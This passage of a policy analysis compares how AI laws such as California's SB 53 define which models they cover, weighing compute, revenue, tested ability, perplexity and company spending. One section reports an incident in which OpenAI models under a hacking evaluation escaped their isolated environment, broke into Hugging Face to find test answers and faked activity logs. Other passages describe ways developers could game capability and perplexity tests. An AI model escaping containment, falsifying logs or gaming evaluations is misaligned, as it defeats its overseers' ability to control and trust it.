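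SB 53 also sorts developers by revenue. In July 2025 legislators added a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said was meant "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". By September they had raised it to $500 million and removed models below the compute threshold from the bill. The committee attributed that removal, along with other changes, to opponents' concerns.

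The revenue test reduces a smaller developer's duties but doesn't remove them:

| Duty for models above 10^26 FLOP | Developers with up to $500 million in revenue | Developers with more |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
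| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments for each new model | No | Yes |
| Regularly send the state summaries of risks from using models internally | No | Yes |

None of these duties applies to a model below the compute threshold, even if its developer is very large. The law encourages but doesn't require frontier developers to report incidents involving their other foundation models.

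Legislators knew this left a gap. They wrote in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that new legislation might then be necessary. They also wrote that they left these models out in 2025 to avoid burdening smaller companies.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois soon passed similar laws. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says SB 53 inspired them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and like SB 53 it places duties only on developers.

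The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered more small models than the current law does. It treated a distilled model as a frontier model if the larger model it was distilled from was one and the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. New York dropped this provision in March 2026. Illinois's law, SB 315, uses the same 10^26 threshold as the California and New York laws.

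Suppose a company trains a large model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, for well over $100 million, then distils it into a 30-billion-parameter model using 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, as in the EU example. Training the small model costs about $10 million if a data-centre chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. New York's original definition would have covered the small model, but the amended one doesn't because the model's training used only a fourteenth of the threshold compute.

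### The case for counting compute

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo et al., 2025) agrees with Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute should serve as a first filter.

Developers can calculate a model's training compute before they train it, which gives compute a big practical advantage over test scores. A company that plans to train a model with 100 billion active parameters on 100 trillion tokens can work out that the run will take about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. But it can't know how much virology the model will learn until much of the training is over, and by then it may already have a dangerous model.

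Training compute is also easier to measure than capability. Two laboratories can test the same model for hacking skill and get different results because one gave it better tools or more attempts. They should roughly agree on its training compute if they know the number of active parameters and training tokens, or which chips the developer used and for how long.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the definitions are to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute meets these criteria better than any test of dangerous capability.

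A compute threshold also exempts most small developers, because large training runs are expensive. At the chip prices assumed above, 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million and 10^25 FLOP about $14 million. No university laboratory will cross either threshold by accident, though a well-funded start-up could afford a run of 10^25 FLOP.

### The case against it

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold to work.

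One reason is that better algorithms and data let developers achieve more with less compute. Hooker points out that Llama 3 8B outperformed the older Falcon 180B, which had more than 20 times as many parameters. By the usual formula, the Llama model also took about a fifth of the compute to train. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year, which implies a roughly 200-fold fall in the three years after Biden signed the order. That estimate may not hold for every ability, but even a much slower rate would have made 10^26 a far weaker filter than it was in 2023.

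Distillation also gives a model ability that came from another model's compute. The EU counts the compute used to generate private synthetic training text. SB 53's definition lists fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" but not synthetic text, so a developer could plausibly leave that compute out.

Compute used to answer prompts doesn't count toward the threshold either. A model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before answering uses about 20 times as much compute as one that writes 1,000, and it will often solve harder problems. A user can also run the model a hundred times and keep the best result. Neither method changes the training compute, so a model below the threshold can become considerably more capable after release if someone uses more compute to run it.

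Better algorithms are a good reason to revise a threshold often, but not to stop counting compute. Distillation and the use of more compute when a model answers are harder to address by changing the number, because they weaken the link between training compute and ability. But nearly all the most capable models still come from companies that do very large training runs, so training compute remains useful for identifying frontier models.

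Experts whom Newsom had asked for advice after vetoing SB 1047 took a middle position in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). They thought training compute was the most attractive cost-based measure, but that regulators should combine it with others for most purposes. They were wary of thresholds based on a developer's size. SB 53 combines compute with revenue, but revenue shows how much regulation a company can afford and very little about how dangerous its models are.

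### Why the law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share open models and data, revealed that an intruder had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions in its systems within hours. Days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released.

OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. According to KQED, the models ran in an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service for fetching software. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, reasoning that it might have the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped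 the intrusion without OpenAI's help.

Mission Local, citing a later investigation by the research group METR, reports that about 700 agents joined the attack and that agents faked parts of their activity logs.

A state official told a hearing in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, but did not specify which threshold. It could have been the compute threshold, but the law's definition of a critical safety incident provides a simpler explanation. The definition has four categories:

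| Category | Did the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|
| Theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, causing death or injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident | No |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | No |
| A frontier model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

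Three of the categories require serious harm. Nobody reported deaths or injuries, or damage anywhere near $1 billion, so those categories would not have applied even if the models had used 10^27 FLOP or the threshold had been 10^25.

The deception category is less clear. Faking activity logs looks like deceiving the developer, but the law makes an exception for evaluations designed to bring out such deception. KQED reads that exception as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. However, OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure hacking rather than deception, so the state could probably have argued that the exception didn't apply. It would also have had to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

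The models may also have fallen below the compute threshold. OpenAI has not published their training compute, so outsiders can't rule this out. If the models did fall below it, the law would not have covered them, whatever harm they caused.

The stage of development is a weaker explanation, at least for models that have finished training, because SB 53 also applies to unreleased models. Its incident reports must state whether a model was in internal use, and the largest developers must send the state government summaries of the risks from such use. The law may not cover a model partway through training, because it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations.

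Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. The company also wants it to cover conduct that could get past another company's security and expose confidential information. The Hugging Face break-in would fit that description without anyone being hurt, so the proposal would change what counts as an incident as well as when the law applies.

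California's own experts made similar recommendations in a November report. The main proposals in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) include wider incident reporting, independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, and baseline standards for all AI companies, but not a lower compute threshold. This fits the view that the gap came mainly from the law's narrow definition of an incident, though it doesn't establish why the state exempted this incident.

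The vetoed SB 1047 supports the same view. Wiener told Mission Local that the bill would have covered the break-in. It used the same 10^26 threshold as SB 53, but its definition of a safety incident included some events that only increased the risk of serious harm. If Wiener is right, the models were above the threshold, and the bills differ on the break-in because they define a safety incident differently.

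The break-in is therefore weak evidence about where to set a compute threshold. It is stronger evidence that a law can cover a model without requiring anyone to report what the model did. Falling outside SB 53 also did not shield OpenAI from legal action. California's attorney general sued the company over the attacks in November, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

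### Most Claude models fall below the threshold

McCandlish's disclosure is much stronger evidence against the 10^26 figure. McCandlish, a founder of Anthropic, helped write the 2020 paper on scaling laws that the usual compute formula comes from. SB 53 took effect in January 2026 with the stated aim of tracking the most advanced AI systems. In the law's first year, most new models from a leading developer did not reach the threshold.

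SB 53 didn't require Anthropic to publish risk assessments for those models or report incidents involving them. Anthropic publishes detailed system cards anyway, so the public may have lost little in this case. But Anthropic could stop, and another company with similar models could legally publish nothing.

Because Haiku 5.5 is the small model in its range, it was very probably below the threshold. Anthropic thinks the model could help with chemical and biological weapons. That help is close to the first kind of catastrophic risk in SB 53, which is expert-level help in making such weapons. The law's findings describe dangerous models below its threshold as a future problem, but that problem may have arrived within about a year.

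The gap also makes SB 53 less useful for its main purpose. According to *Trust but Verify*, the law is meant to produce evidence about AI risks that lawmakers can use later, and which companies it should cover is still an open question. If it covers only a few models from each leading developer, it will produce much less evidence.

Outsiders couldn't have discovered the problem by themselves either. They can in principle verify training compute, but Anthropic doesn't publish the parameter or token counts they would need, and a company that owns its chips has no cloud provider to confirm the figures. A compute threshold is therefore easy to verify only if developers have to disclose their compute to somebody. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

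A model trained with little compute can still have many parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion. McCandlish's statement is about compute, so Anthropic's models could have many or few parameters.

A model trained with little compute wasn't necessarily trained to be safe. SB 53 would treat two models with the same compute identically, even if only one developer had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and trained its model to refuse harmful requests. Safety training even moves a model slightly closer to the threshold, because the law counts the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

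The fact that small models sometimes behave well does not mean regulators can relax about models below the 10^26 threshold. Most of the evidence for this good behaviour comes from models far below that level, and the behaviour depends on how developers trained them.

### Anthropic's proposal and the cost to start-ups

Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers would match the EU's figure. It would cover all of these developers' models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, probably including many of the Claude models that SB 53 does not cover. It would also cover a new model trained with as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B.

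A threshold of 10^25 operations would still miss some capable models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which falls just under it, and the distilled model in the New York example. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling sixfold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold makes up for only about 15 months of progress. Legislators would have to keep lowering it to cover the same abilities.

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to the proposal on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he said leading models use about 100 times as much compute as the 10^25 threshold. Rules at that level could therefore burden start-ups and independent developers, while richer companies could easily absorb the cost.

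The comparison with leading models looks less damaging after McCandlish's disclosure. Some models may use 10^27 FLOP. But if most of the year's Claude models used less than 10^26, then many models at or near the frontier use less than ten times 10^25 FLOP. A threshold 100 times higher than 10^25 would exclude nearly all of them.

Sacks's point about cost is sound if the threshold applies to everyone. Suppose compliance costs $2 million a year. That would add a seventh to the costs of a start-up that spends $14 million on a training run of 10^25 FLOP. A company with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.4 per cent of it on compliance. Start-ups would have good reason to stay below the threshold or avoid training their own models.

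But Anthropic proposed the threshold for large developers, and a revenue test like SB 53's would answer most of this objection. A start-up with $50 million in revenue could train a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and have no obligations under the lower threshold. If anything, rules that apply only to large companies give their smaller competitors an advantage. Start-ups could still be affected indirectly, for instance if a large developer raised its prices or delayed a model that they build on.

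A revenue test also has to count related companies together, as SB 53 does, or a large developer could train its models through a small subsidiary. This rule could cover a start-up that a large company controls, which seems fair, since the parent can pay. An independent start-up that only rents chips from a large company would remain exempt.

The bigger weakness of a revenue test is that it could leave some potentially dangerous models uncovered. A new laboratory might raise $2 billion from investors and train an extremely capable model before it sells anything. With no revenue, it would be exempt from any rule limited to companies above $500 million, although it could easily afford to comply. SB 53 also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a fast-growing company could remain exempt for most of a year after it became large.

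Spending on compute would be a better test of whether such a laboratory can afford to comply. RAISE originally used a spending test, covering developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models. A law could cover any developer that exceeds either a revenue or a spending threshold, which would exempt a start-up with one $14 million training run but not the laboratory with $2 billion. Using both thresholds would be slightly more complicated and would require developers to disclose their spending.

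A university or a small company that publishes a dangerous specialised model would meet neither test. Sacks's objection and Anthropic's proposal both concern general-purpose models from companies that can train near the frontier.

California can't lower its threshold by regulation, because the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to enact. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department must follow any definition adopted in federal law, to the extent that it suits SB 53's purposes, so if Congress chose 10^25, California would probably do the same.

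## Proposals to regulate by tested ability or by developer

A lower compute threshold would soon be outdated too. Some critics therefore want laws to sort AI models or their developers by test results, skill at predicting text, research budgets or the compute used to answer users.

A good replacement would let developers know in advance whether a rule covers them, let outsiders check this, and be hard to game. It should also exempt a small model that is weak and carefully trained, but cover one trained for something dangerous.

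### A definition based on tested ability

In August 2026 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, asked Congress to define frontier AI by the capabilities that matter for the risks the laws address, such as mass casualties, instead of by fixed numbers. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, write the definition in consultation with companies and update it regularly as AI changes.

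The think tank argues that compute thresholds cover too many models and still miss some capable ones. It cites Epoch AI's projection that about 30 notable models will pass 10^26 FLOP by 2027, and more than 200 by the end of the decade, many more than lawmakers had in mind. Meanwhile, a distilled model can have the same abilities as a much larger one and face none of the same rules.

The first complaint looks weaker after Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models. Projections like Epoch AI's depend on outside estimates of compute, and McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). The second complaint looks stronger, because some Claude models below the threshold were among those advancing the frontier. McCandlish also wants rules to account for what models can do.

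Advance notice is the weak point of any rule based on tests, because a company can plan its compute but can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. It can forecast the results from smaller models, but in *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes large training runs as experiments that sometimes surprise the company. To deal with this, a law could presume that a model is covered until tests show otherwise.

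Outsiders can check the results if they get enough time with a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. Choosing the legal threshold is harder. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (2026) argues that test scores can usually show which of two models is better but not how much better. A small rise in score could mean a huge gain in real ability on some tasks and almost none on others. This matters less to a regulator than to a forecaster, because a legal threshold only needs the ranking. But before a regulator can set the threshold at a score of 60, somebody has to work out what a person could do with a model that scores 60.

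A rule based on tested ability would make developers want low test scores instead of the high ones they usually seek. Low scores are easy to get. A company could give the model poor tools, allow it one attempt per problem, or use a method that hides knowledge without removing it. Circuit breaking, for example, matched data filtering on tests of hazardous biology until somebody retrained the model. So the tester has to try hard to draw out the model's most dangerous abilities, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

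Testing every model thoroughly is too expensive. If a thorough test cost $100,000, testing 5,000 open models would cost $500 million. A regulator would need a cheap way to decide which models to test, and training compute is the obvious candidate. So a definition based on ability would probably supplement a compute threshold instead of replacing it.

A test of ability treats a weak, well-behaved small model correctly, because the model scores low. It can also catch a dangerous specialised model, but only if the definition covers that model. The think tank defines "frontier models" as a small group of highly capable general-purpose models, which would exclude Evo 2 and a small model trained only to find software flaws. The federal body could write separate tests for specialised models if Congress allowed it.

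The think tank wants the category to stay small and to depend on dangerous abilities, but these aims can conflict. If 50 models could help someone make a biological weapon, a regulator could keep the category small only by excluding most of them.

### Perplexity as a single yardstick

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki proposed perplexity as a single measure that all developers could share. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. Developers would agree on a series of limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not pass any limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The proposal aims to slow down the most advanced developers, but a regulator could also use perplexity to decide which models a law covers.

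Suppose two models read a line of code four tokens long. At each step, each model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The table gives the probability each model assigned to the token that actually came next.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 50% | 80% |
| Second token | 25% | 40% |
| Third token | 50% | 80% |
| Fourth token | 25% | 40% |
| Log-perplexity | 1.04 | 0.57 |
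| Perplexity | 2.8 | 1.8 |

Log-perplexity, which developers also call the loss, is the average of the natural logarithms of the four probabilities, with the minus sign dropped. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. Model A's perplexity of 2.8 means it was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens. Lower values mean better predictions, so a limit on ability would set a minimum value.

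OpenAI measures its models on its own internal source code. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99.

Perplexity has advantages over most tests. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it has kept working as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Developers can also use scaling laws to forecast it before a training run. It also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a compute threshold misses. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thought it much better than compute for this reason, though not necessarily the right measure.

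### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 research on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit on its own, because it describes the model after pretraining, before reinforcement learning has taught the model to solve problems and write code.

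Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability. Faisal reports the figures below in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026).

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Loss also failed to track ability at Anthropic, where three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a good loss guarantees a minimum level of ability but doesn't cap it.

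These examples are from 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI's pretraining had stalled. *Don't Worry About the Vase* points out that GPT-5.2 was little better by this measure than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, but that GPT-6.2 was far better than GPT-5.2. Perplexity may therefore follow progress more closely now than it did then, but it still would not have shown the arrival of reasoning models, probably the biggest change of those years.

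In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Ivanov fitted an equation to 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to predict a model's capability score from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models as a group. If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov does not assume, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

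A perplexity limit might not achieve even that, because developers would respond to it. Kaplan expects them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Faisal reports Kaplan's concern that they would build smaller pretrained models and train them harder afterwards. The limit could therefore lead to more small models made dangerous by their training.

The number is also easy to distort. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, but it could be excellent at everything else. A developer could distort the number more subtly by training a model with a log-perplexity of 0.88 to give one token in every hundred a probability of one in a million. Each of those tokens would add 13.8 to the total, raising the average to about 1.01 and making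 the model look worse than GPT-3.5. An auditor would need to see the individual probabilities to spot this.

Scores can mislead even when no one manipulates them. *Don't Worry About the Vase* notes that results depend on how a model divides text into tokens and on its training data. Kaplan warns against comparing the heights of OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves, since each company used its own data and units.

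*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the more accurate of two models doesn't always have the better (lower) perplexity, because perplexity heavily penalises confident mistakes. Suppose one model's top guess is right 90 per cent of the time, and it gives the correct token a probability of 99 per cent when it is right but only 0.01 per cent when it is wrong. Its log-perplexity is 0.93. A second model is right 70 per cent of the time, and gives the correct token a probability of 60 per cent when it is right and 20 per cent when it is wrong. Its log-perplexity is lower, at 0.84.

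A regulator could solve some of these problems. Ivanov scored every model on the same recent texts, adjusted for differences in how the models split text into tokens, and got similar results from code and web pages. But this was possible because the models' weights are public. For a closed model, an outsider would need access to the version from before reinforcement learning, which companies rarely share, and to texts that no developer had trained on.

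Perplexity is least useful for small specialised models. Evo 2 would score very poorly on source code, and there is no sensible way to score a drug-design model on it, so both would look harmless. A small chatbot would also be permitted, but because it predicts text poorly rather than because of any safety training.

Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measures: a score for general ability after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside each company would check all three. The third measure describes a company more than a model, since it depends on how staff use all the company's models.

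### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan had already argued for regulating the few companies that spend the most on AI research and development, instead of deciding model by model what the law covers. Many of the risks come from how a company behaves, such as how well it protects its research from theft or what it lets unreleased models do on its own network, and training compute is a poor guide to that behavior.

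The events of 2026 strengthen their argument. Such a rule would have covered every Claude model released that year, regardless of its compute, if Anthropic's spending was high enough. It would also have covered OpenAI's models at every stage of training. However, the state would still have needed a broader definition of an incident to require a report on the Hugging Face break-in.

This approach does best on advance notice. If the threshold were $1 billion a year, a company would know from its budget, often a year ahead, whether the law would apply, without having to guess how a training run would turn out.

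Outsiders could check the figure against company accounts, which auditors already examine, but it would be hard to decide what counts. Engineers at a technology company may improve a language model in the morning and a search engine in the afternoon, and the same chips can train new models and serve customers. A company close to the threshold could label some of its research as product work or move it to an affiliate. Hiding several billion dollars would be much harder, so the companies that avoided the threshold this way would probably be those near it, not the leading developers.

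*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* objects that small firms can build risky models too. The costs of earlier experiments support this objection. O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining for under $476,000, and Maiwald and colleagues restored a protein model's knowledge of viruses for about $80. Any spending threshold high enough to spare ordinary start-ups would be far too high to cover projects of that size.

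Regulating by developer also makes no allowance for a small model trained to be safe. The rule exempts the model if a start-up makes it, but covers it if a large developer makes it, along with everything else that company does. Duties such as guarding against theft or reporting incidents cost a large developer little extra for one more model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal targets the most advanced developers, so its failure to cover small specialised models is a reason to add other rules, not to reject it. The California report calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommends choosing them to fit the policy's goal. It also says lawmakers should be ready to replace a measure, not just change the cutoff. Research spending is a suitable measure for rules about how companies behave, but not for rules about what a downloaded model can do.

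### Compute used in answering

Compute used in answering can partly replace training compute. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the hypothetical case of an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately, but only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many times. Ansari found that the EU's threshold, the revoked US order and Britain's planned rules do not address this kind of compute.

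Ansari listed 20 ways to regulate AI while it is running. They fall into three groups: monitoring use, verifying claims such as which model a company is running, and enforcing limits. Ansari rated how ready each one is, using evidence from four commercial providers. Fifteen of the 20 already have a technical basis in commercial products.

A mechanism got the top rating if a major provider already used the underlying technology, even if nobody had built it into a system that a government could rely on. The ratings depend partly on judgement. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms and agreed exactly on five.

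The ratings apply when the company cooperates and the user has limited skill. Ansari judged none of the 20 adequate against a government that runs models itself and wants to evade the rules. Someone who fine-tunes a model can also remove any limits built into it, although limits on the provider's platform may still apply.

A simple threshold on answering compute would be hard to set. Suppose an attacker uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro to look for a software flaw, with 1,000 attempts of 20,000 tokens each. The model uses 49 billion parameters per token, so the search takes about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, or one five-millionth of the EU's training threshold. A software company whose programming agents write 20 million tokens with the same model uses as much compute in a day. A regulator could not tell the attacker from the company by compute alone, and Puri's fraud campaigns were similarly hard to separate from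 ordinary business.

Cloud providers could learn more by checking who their biggest customers are. Ansari cites proposals for them to verify customers' identities, as banks do. Verification is easier when one customer rents thousands of chips for three months to train a model than when millions of customers send short requests. One person can also spread requests across many accounts, and inspecting what people ask raises privacy problems.

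These duties would mostly fall on the provider running the model, so a developer that only publishes weights might never know whether the duties apply. They also would not cover people who run small models at home. Someone who downloads a program like DeepNude and uses it on a gaming computer has no provider to keep records or block their access. Monitoring by providers is more promising for the most capable models, because few people can run those themselves.

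### Credit for safe training

None of these proposals directly rewards a developer for training a model to be safer. A law could do so by placing lighter duties on the developer of any model that passes a set of safety tests. Under a compute threshold, a company gets no legal benefit from spending months on refusal training. The EU's rule for "similarly safe or safer" models is a small step towards giving credit for safety, but it doesn't allow good behaviour to offset greater ability.

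The obvious risk is that developers would train for the test, which can happen even without dishonesty. A company might try several training methods, keep the one that scores best, and end up with a method that works better on the test's questions than in real use. Anthropic saw something like this when it trained models on prompts close to its blackmail test. Developers would be more tempted to train for the test as passing became more valuable. Keeping the questions secret and changing them regularly would help, especially if someone other than the developer ran the test.

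In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues examined a less obvious problem with what the tests measure. They combined many models' scores on ordinary tests, such as mathematics and general knowledge, into a single measure of ability, then calculated how closely the results of each safety test correlated with that measure.

Scores on many safety tests closely followed general ability. For TruthfulQA the correlation was about 0.8, so a model's general ability largely predicted its truthfulness score. A developer could therefore raise a model's safety score by making the model larger and present this as progress on safety, which the researchers call "safetywashing". On tests of hazardous knowledge, however, more capable models scored as more dangerous. The researchers recommend that anyone who introduces a safety test also report how strongly its scores correlate with general ability.

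Suppose a credit scheme gave a model lighter duties if fewer than 15 per cent of disguised harmful requests succeeded. Of the twelve models in Pal's results, only Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Gemini models would qualify. Every model with fewer than 70 billion parameters would fail, although those models could do the least harm. DeepSeek-V3 would get lighter duties because of its refusals, even though anyone who downloads the model can remove them.

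Such tests still have value despite the correlation. If a more capable model repeats fewer myths, its users are better off, whatever the reason. The correlation can also change, as it did on TruthfulQA. But a credit scheme is supposed to give developers a reason to do safety work, and it can't do that if their models would pass without that work.

Some of the same researchers later built MASK, an honesty test on which models trained with more compute did not score higher. It is therefore possible to design a safety test that doesn't simply measure ability.

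A regulator could instead compare each model with others of similar ability. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini would do well, since it resisted disguised requests far better than other models of similar size. This comparison would reward effort more fairly, but it would also give lighter duties to Phi-3.5-mini, which answered a quarter of those requests.

Data filtering needs no separate credit if a law already tests for dangerous abilities. A model trained without hazardous biology data should score lower on the biology test, even after testers have retrained it, so its developer would already face lighter duties. Refusal training leaves the ability in place, so the most a regulator could safely offer for it is less paperwork. The regulator shouldn't reduce testing, because a model that refuses well this year may stop after an update or a new kind of attack.
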